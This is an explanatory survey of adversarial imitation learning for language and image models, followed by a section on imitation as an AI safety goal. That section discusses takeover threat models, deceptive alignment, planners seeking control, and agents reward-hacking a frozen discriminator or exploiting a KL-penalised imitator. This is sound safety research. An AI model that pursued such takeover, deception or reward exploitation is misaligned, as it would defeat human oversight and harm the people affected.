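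Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that this is a game between two players. One player chooses a reward $r$ that is higher for the expert's answers than for the model's. The other chooses a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the previous version of the model, $\pi^k$. If $\beta$ is the weight on staying close, the best policy is proportional to $\pi^k e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

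$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^k(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is therefore a measure of how much more probable the new model makes an answer than the old one did, and a single network can play both parts. SPIN minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}\big)$$

Both answers already exist when this training starts, so no gradient has to pass through the choice of tokens.

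With ideal training, each round produces a policy proportional to $(\pi^k)^{1-1/\beta}(\pi_E)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi^k$ is the current policy and $\pi_E$ is the expert's. Li and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is at least 1, each round reduces the forward KL divergence to at most $1-1/\beta$ times its previous value. Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%. With $\beta=2$, the model moves to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds. With $\beta=0.5$, which the proof doesn't cover, it would jump to 94%, return to 50% and repeat.

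SPIN minimises the same divergence as SFT, so the intended result is the same. With a linear loss instead of the logarithmic one, the game minimises total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

Li and colleagues' objection to SPIN is that its reward has no limit. Some example answers are no better than the model's own, yet the loss keeps pushing their rewards apart. Their alternative, SPIF, gives the reward fixed targets:

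$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big(r - \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\Big[\big(r + \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the rewards. This corresponds to a form of the $\chi^2$ divergence, and the optimal reward is the same bounded one as in LS-IQ. An answer that the expert and the model are equally likely to give gets zero reward. SPIF also penalises large changes between rounds.

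Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 chat examples. SPACE, in the table below, is another variant of SPIN.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
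| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 33.4 | 36.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

(Percentages correct after three rounds of self-play. The first three rows average tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.)

SPIN scored within 0.2 points of SFT on the four benchmarks, as one might expect from two methods with the same target. SPIF scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than SFT on those benchmarks, and about 3 points higher in maths. SPIF's training was also steadier. Its gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100, while SPIN's started at around 10,000 and fell to around 0.0001. In a longer run, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limits of imitation.

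One of their sample answers suggests that a model can learn the form of an answer before its content. The question was where to try traditional sweets in Jaipur, and the example answer named a shop and gave its age. The original model recommended a market area. After one round of training, the model also named a shop and gave its age, but it was not the shop in the example.

### Copying a closed model from its text

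*Distillation* trains a small student model to copy a larger teacher model. If the teacher is a commercial model, developers can often get its answers but not its token probabilities. According to *SODA* (2026), the standard method in that case is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which is SFT on the teacher's answers. Other methods train the student on its own answers, but most need the teacher's probabilities to score them.

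In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a discriminator as the judge. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score, $D$. It trains to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This pushes the teacher's score above the student's for the same prompt, and the student trains with GRPO to raise its own score. Before this contest begins, both networks have a warm-up, in which the student trains on the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

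The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts. To grade a student, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and scored the student's answer against it:

| Student | Chat: before | SeqKD | GAD | Other sets: before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
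| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

(The chat prompts resemble those used in training. The last three columns average three other sets of prompts.)

GAD beat SeqKD in every case. Human judges also preferred it, with a win rate above 50% and a loss rate below 30% in almost all comparisons. But these scores don't measure how closely the student imitates the teacher. The teacher scored 51.7 on the chat prompts and 49.8 on the others, less than the largest GAD student. The SeqKD student, trained by cloning, imitated the teacher more literally, sharing more short word sequences with it. Chi and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the teacher's wording.

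The discriminator has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues trained one in advance and froze it, the student began exploiting its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD showed no such problem over thousands of steps. The discriminator's warm-up also mattered, since without it the 7B student scored 49.0 on the chat prompts, slightly below SeqKD.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) modify GAD in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They first prove that the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the opposite. A then scores higher than B by $\log 16$, or about 2.77. These scores swing from one update to the next if the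 student's probabilities do.

To steady them, Ma and colleagues draw half of the discriminator's comparisons from recent versions of the student, much as DAC does with its replay buffer. If those versions gave each answer half the time, the gap falls to 2.01. As in DAC, the old data also introduce a bias. A student that already matched the teacher's 80% would still face a gap of 0.77 in favour of A, which would push it past 80%. Keeping only recent answers in the pool should limit this bias.

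The change raised scores from GAD-style training by 1 to 2 points on average across two student models, three judge models and four chat benchmarks. The number of times the discriminator's accuracy dipped below chance fell from six to one.

In other projects, the student still learns from its own behaviour, but the judge or the setting is different. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores the student's answers against written criteria, which it derives by comparing the teacher's answers with the student's. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies with a reward learned from a teacher's recorded trajectories.

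### Learning a reward for reasoning

GAD's discriminator gives one score to a whole answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a discriminator that can score every token of a worked solution. The method is called R-AIRL because it uses AIRL's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, for each token.

A plain discriminator might learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label the model's solution as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions to which the researchers have added errors.

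Three measures stabilise the training. The discriminator learns from a buffer of the 50 most recent batches, it is updated three times for each update of the policy, and the rewards have upper and lower limits. The limits mattered little in a test on one small model, where accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with various limits and was 58% with none.

The main experiments compared rewards at three levels of detail with SFT, and with reinforcement learning from a program that checks the final answer:

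| Task and model | SFT | Reward on last token | Every 15 tokens | Every token | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| School maths, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
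| Mixed subjects, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Medicine, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

(Percentages of questions answered correctly.)

A reward on the last token alone beat SFT in seven of the nine cases. The gains in maths were about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains were at most 1.7 points, within the margin of error of about two points on each score. On competition maths problems, Qwen3-4B solved only 3% to 4% with either method.

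Much of the gain seems to come from the labels. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy in school maths without the rule about matching final answers and 56% with it. The rule makes the expert's answers nearly an answer key, so these results are only weak evidence that pure imitation through a discriminator works.

Scoring every token made training less stable, and accuracy sometimes stalled or fell while the learned reward rose. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's errors on individual tokens add noise to the reward.

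The detailed scores were more useful after training. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the reward fell most near the error in up to 86% of cases, compared with 56% by chance. Using the discriminator to help choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, it stays useful after training because there are still right and wrong answers to tell apart.

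### An image model with two ways to learn

Pixel values are continuous, so a discriminator's gradient can pass straight into an image generator. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compare training with this gradient to a reward-based method. They trained FLUX on 13,000 images from one of Google's Gemini models, one per prompt. FLUX is a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps.

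The gradient version, FAIL-PD, adds noise to an image that FLUX has generated, then estimates the clean image again with a single step of the network. The discriminator's gradient passes back through only that step, which takes much less computation than going back through all 28 generation steps. This is close to conditional GAN training.

The other version, FAIL-PG, uses GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$. A policy gradient needs the probability of each image, which a flow model can't easily compute. FAIL-PG therefore uses the change in the model's ordinary training loss to estimate how much that probability has changed. It also works for image generators that produce discrete tokens.

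| Method | Training steps | Prompt-following score | Distance from expert images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | none | 51.8 | 18.3 |
| SFT | not given | 58.2 | 9.6 |
| Frozen reward model | 400 | 58.0 | not given |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.8 | 2.5 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.4 | 3.8 |

(The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of image features are, multiplied by 1,000. The frozen reward model trained on the same expert images and passed its gradient to FLUX.)

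FAIL-PG learned faster but collapsed after about 450 steps. FAIL-PD was still improving at 2,000 steps, when its distance from the expert images had fallen to 2.2. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which shows how to change an image, while a reward only measures how good the image is. FAIL-PG lasted 800 steps when they left out images that had drifted unusually far from the original model.

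Both versions started from the SFT model. Without that start, FAIL-PD's prompt-following score dropped to 55.2, and FAIL-PG could collapse within about 100 steps. The frozen reward model's score peaked early and then declined, much like that of the student trained against GAD's frozen discriminator.

### Variety of outputs

Most of these experiments scored the quality of individual outputs, so a model could do well by repeating the same good answer each time it was given a prompt. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues improved results by choosing among 16 solutions, so the solutions must have differed, but the study didn't count distinct methods of reasoning.

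In theory, GAD can reduce the variety of the student's answers. With an ideal discriminator, its reward is the same log-ratio as AIRL's, so the student minimises reverse KL. A student that can't match the teacher then tends to concentrate on some of the teacher's modes. Chi and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with ten possible outputs, where the teacher had several modes and the student was a single bell curve. SeqKD spread the student over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on the modes it could reach. They consider this an advantage for distillation, but they didn't measure the variety of the language models' answers.

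The FAIL study did compare whole distributions, using 1,024 expert images and FLUX's images for the same prompts. A small distance between the two sets is evidence against a collapse onto a few kinds of picture. It doesn't show whether FLUX can still generate several different pictures for one prompt, because the expert set has only one picture for each. The training data also have only one picture per prompt, so the discriminator does little to encourage variety within a prompt.

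Zeng and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence that inverse reinforcement learning on fixed sets of example answers kept the model's answers diverse while improving its task performance. That method doesn't generate new text during training, so the finding may not carry over to GAD. A direct test would be to sample many answers to the same prompt from both teacher and student, then compare how often each kind of answer appears.

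## Being indistinguishable from a human as a safety goal

Engineers usually copy an expert because the expert does a task well. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, took up adversarial imitation as a way to make systems safe. If nobody can tell a system's behaviour from a trusted human's, the system should do nothing that the human wouldn't do.

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano uses "copycat" for a system that predicts what its user would do in its place, and does that. A copycat won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to write down what people value to get this assurance.

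Christiano considers two early objections manageable. The user isn't in the AI's situation, but can demonstrate what to do by operating the AI remotely. The user may be bad at the task, but can demonstrate it with help from other AI systems. He suspects that imitation could far exceed human performance in this way, though he calls that an open question.

### Robust human imitation

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list "robust human imitation" among eight research problems. They think it is probably impossible to specify a complete objective for a general-purpose AI by hand, so they propose that the system instead aim to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. If it succeeded, they argue, the outcome would be no worse than if the human had had the system's abilities.

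It is hard to find a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves. A carelessly defined score could even reward a system for operating on the human's brain to find out what the human would have done.

Taylor and colleagues imagine a system A that has to answer questions as a particular person would, given a large set of that person's earlier answers. One option is to train A adversarially, with a second system, B, as the discriminator. This works only if B is capable enough. If B can judge grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

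As with the Klask-playing policy, a discriminator close to chance is reassuring only if it could have spotted the differences that matter.

Taylor and colleagues also doubt that imitation will scale to hard tasks. Imitating an engineer who is designing a new jet engine may require a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

### A discriminator or a likelihood score

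Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with scoring a model by the log-probability it gives to the human's actual answers. If the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a discriminator can tell them apart by checking their answers, which is much easier than solving the puzzles. A low log-probability is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model is poor or that the human's answers are hard to predict.

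Adversarial training also has a computational advantage over likelihood scoring. If an efficient program can imitate the human, a generator running that program will score well. Likelihood scoring does not guarantee this. For example, suppose a person picks two large prime numbers and reports only their product. A generator can imitate this by multiplying two primes, but a model that has to give the reported number its exact probability must work out whether it is a product of two such primes, which is much harder.

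Taylor and colleagues describe a similar limit for variational autoencoders, which can efficiently imitate a person only through steps that the model can also run in reverse.

An imitator can differ from the human in ways that matter but are hard for a discriminator to detect. Making the discriminator more capable than the imitator doesn't necessarily help, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to recognise. The discriminator also can't simply inspect the imitator's internal workings, because the human has no matching record and the comparison would reveal which one is the imitator.

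Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone spotting the difference. If a model gives mostly an unusual subset of the answers a human might give, most of the human's real answers fall outside that subset and get a low probability. However, likelihood scoring requires extra computation, which may make it impractical.

### The robot that learns to drop the blocks

Both methods work poorly when the learner can't do what the human does. In Christiano's example, a human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail just as the human does.

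We would like the robot to stack slowly. The table compares a robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time with one that always fails, treating quick success, slow success and failure as three separate outcomes:

| Robot | Same outcome as the human | Best possible guessing accuracy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 97.5% | infinite | 3.00 | 0.593 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | 97.5% | infinite | infinite | 0.658 |

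Christiano argues that always failing is the best imitation by many natural definitions. JS and reverse KL agree with him. Accuracy at guessing which of the two produced an attempt doesn't separate the robots, and forward KL is infinite for both because neither ever succeeds quickly. (If we gave both robots the same tiny chance of a quick success, forward KL would also favour the one that otherwise always fails.)

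GAIL's reward leads to the same result. For the robot that usually succeeds, an optimal discriminator outputs 0 for slow success, which the human never demonstrates, and one half for failure. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, slow success gets 0 and failure gets 0.69. As the robot fails more often, the reward for failure drops to 0.05, but it stays above the reward for slow success.

One fix is to hide the time from the discriminator, which would then be unable to distinguish the slow robot from the human. But someone has to decide which differences to hide, and each hidden difference weakens the assurance that the robot does nothing the human wouldn't.

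Christiano's first suggestion is to return to maximising an objective, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but it brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Meeting halfway

He offers another answer in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where the human adapts to the machine. The AI tries to pass for the human, as usual, and the human tries to pass for the AI as far as possible while still completing the task.

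In the block example, the discriminator first learns that quick towers come from the human. The human then slows down to 10 seconds. Slow towers now look like the human's work, so the robot does better by building them, and if both succeed 95% of the time, the divergence is zero. The robot never receives a reward for a standing tower. It learns the task only because the human insists on completing it, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

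The method can teach only what the human and the AI can both do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI won't learn to move at all. To teach more than this, the human would need help from AI systems trained in earlier rounds, and Christiano is unsure how often that would work.

The discriminator must also be able to tell success from failure, and the human has to understand its judgements well enough to adapt to them. This takes a lot of human work, so Christiano suggests letting the trained AI act alone most of the time. Occasionally the system would pause before acting, a human would propose an action without seeing the AI's, and the discriminator would guess which action was the human's.

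He acknowledges many obstacles to building this, including the need to keep the discriminator and the AI roughly equal in ability. Researchers already do an informal version, since they tend to choose tasks that current systems can perform and to demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy.

### Could a good imitator still be dangerous?

The block-stacking robot is useless but harmless. David Krueger raised a more serious possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). His argument has three steps:

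1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn roughly the process that produces them. That process includes planning.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards the wrong goals and seek things that are useful for almost any goal, which could make it dangerous.

For example, the human may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan with no such limit. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters. He noted that mistakes in the imitation might be fairly harmless, and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to learn planning.

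In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to a sharper version of this argument, which holds that a model will learn "do this optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". They answer that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data, because an optimal planner would seize control of the world to be sure of success, and no human has ever behaved like that. They add that a model that acts like a human in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few would be more complicated than one that always acts like a human.

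Suppose the unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human-like planner, so an ideal learner initially considers it $2^{100}$ times as probable. Suppose also that, in some recorded decisions, it gives the human's action half the probability that the human-like planner does. Each of those decisions halves the unlimited planner's lead. After 100 of them, the two are equally probable, and after 120, the human-like planner is about a million times as probable. Decisions in which both planners give the human's action the same probability don't change the ratio, however many are recorded.

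Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong against a planner that would try to take over the world in the middle of an ordinary task, because almost any recording of human behaviour is evidence against such a planner. The reply is weaker if the planner differs from a human only when some distant opportunity appears and the recordings contain no such opportunity. Neural networks also aren't ideal learners, and one might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning.

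Cohen and Hutter's positive case rests on four premises:

- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
- An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and easy to recognise as one.
- An advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has had the means to take control of humanity, so we can't infer from history what people would do with them. An imitator limited to human abilities would presumably lack the means too, but then its safety would come partly from its weakness. The second premise is more convincing, though it rules out only extinction, not tyranny.

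### Five more arguments

Besides Krueger's argument, Cohen and Hutter answer two arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky and one each from Christiano, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Not all of these people think their own scenarios are likely. Branwen, for instance, considers his only plausible enough to discuss.

| Argument | How imitation leads to danger | Cohen and Hutter's main reply |
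|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part of the model that chooses seeks more resources | Its choices have only ever affected the computation, so it has no reason to consider effects outside it |
| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The model suspects that outside beings produced its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" it expects from them | The data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
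| Character destiny (Branwen) | The model continues a story in which an AI takes over | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | Simulating human reasoning requires a planner, which then plans to gain control | Imitation needs only human-style planning, and nothing carries out the planner's plans |
| Deceptive alignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | A hidden planner imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards | It has no reason to expect an "afterwards", and training would erode it |

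The last reply has two parts. First, a planner inside the model needs to account for only the current prediction, so it needn't represent a world that lasts beyond the next training update. Second, the planner's only useful choice during training is to allow the imitation. A fixed instruction to imitate would work equally well, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter call this second part less than conclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

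### Which replies depend on the training objective

Cohen and Hutter use "imitation" to mean supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning. Adversarial imitation has the same aim but a different training objective, and some of their replies don't apply to it.

The replies to the attention-director and deceptive-alignment arguments depend most on the training objective, because they assume that the model gains nothing from what happens after its current prediction. GAIL's policy acts in an environment and is trained on total future reward, so a planner inside it would have evidence that its actions affect the world and a reason to plan ahead.

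Cohen and Hutter also object that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment involve policy-gradient reinforcement learning, not imitation. GAIL uses policy-gradient reinforcement learning to imitate an expert, so this objection doesn't rule out deceptive alignment in GAIL. The point about erosion is also less certain for GAIL, because the policy's own behaviour determines the data for its next update.

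Part of the reply to Krueger also depends on the training objective. Cohen and Hutter write that training scores an explanation by its fit to the data, so a model that is almost right gets no credit for being close. That is true for likelihood, but with a discriminator, a wrong model gets full credit if the discriminator can't distinguish its output from the expert's. This also applies to a conditional GAN, although it trains on single actions and so doesn't reward a planner for looking further ahead.

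The reply to the Cartesian-demon argument depends on a preference for simple explanations, and the reply to the character-destiny argument depends on what human authors know, so both apply more easily here. The positive case also applies if adversarial training produces humanlike behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from reinforcement learning agents that plan long-term and are trained to be as competent as possible. GAIL falls between the two because it trains an agent to maximise a reward for resembling the expert. Such an agent can exploit flaws in the reward, as the language model trained against a frozen discriminator did.

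### Using an imitator to restrain another system

An imitator that is safe to run may not make another system safe. Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty is a weak safeguard when the reward is flawed.

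The problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Likelihood training makes $KL(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $KL(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small. Safety requires a small $KL(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{human})$, which neither of the others ensures.

Suppose the human never takes some dangerous action, while the imitator gives it a probability of 1% and otherwise matches the human. The imitator's forward KL is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the human is infinite. If the agent takes the dangerous action whenever this choice arises, the penalty is $\log 100$, or 4.6, each time, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

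Training the imitator to minimise Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence wouldn't rule out the dangerous action either, since the divergence here is just 0.003. Reverse KL would be infinite, but in practice an adversarial method can penalise the action only if it appears in training and the discriminator recognises it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more data helps very little when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. In a situation unlike any before, the imitator can't be sure what the human would do, so it has to leave some probability for many actions, especially those that follow a simple rule such as "maximise the reward". The agent can therefore wait for a new situation that is easy to describe, and then pursue the reward at a modest total penalty. The bound on that penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More experience leaves fewer simple situations that are still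 new, but this effect grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent, with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator. The agent exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) proposes an imitator that asks for help. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to consult the human. For example, if the evidence suggests that a pilot turns left between 60% and 80% of the time and right the rest of the time, the imitator could turn left 60% of the time, turn right 20% of the time and ask the pilot in the remaining 20%.

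If an event would have been unlikely with the human in control throughout, a proven bound limits how likely the imitator can make it. The questions also quickly become rarer. An agent kept close to this imitator has much less unfounded probability to exploit. However, the exact method needs far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.
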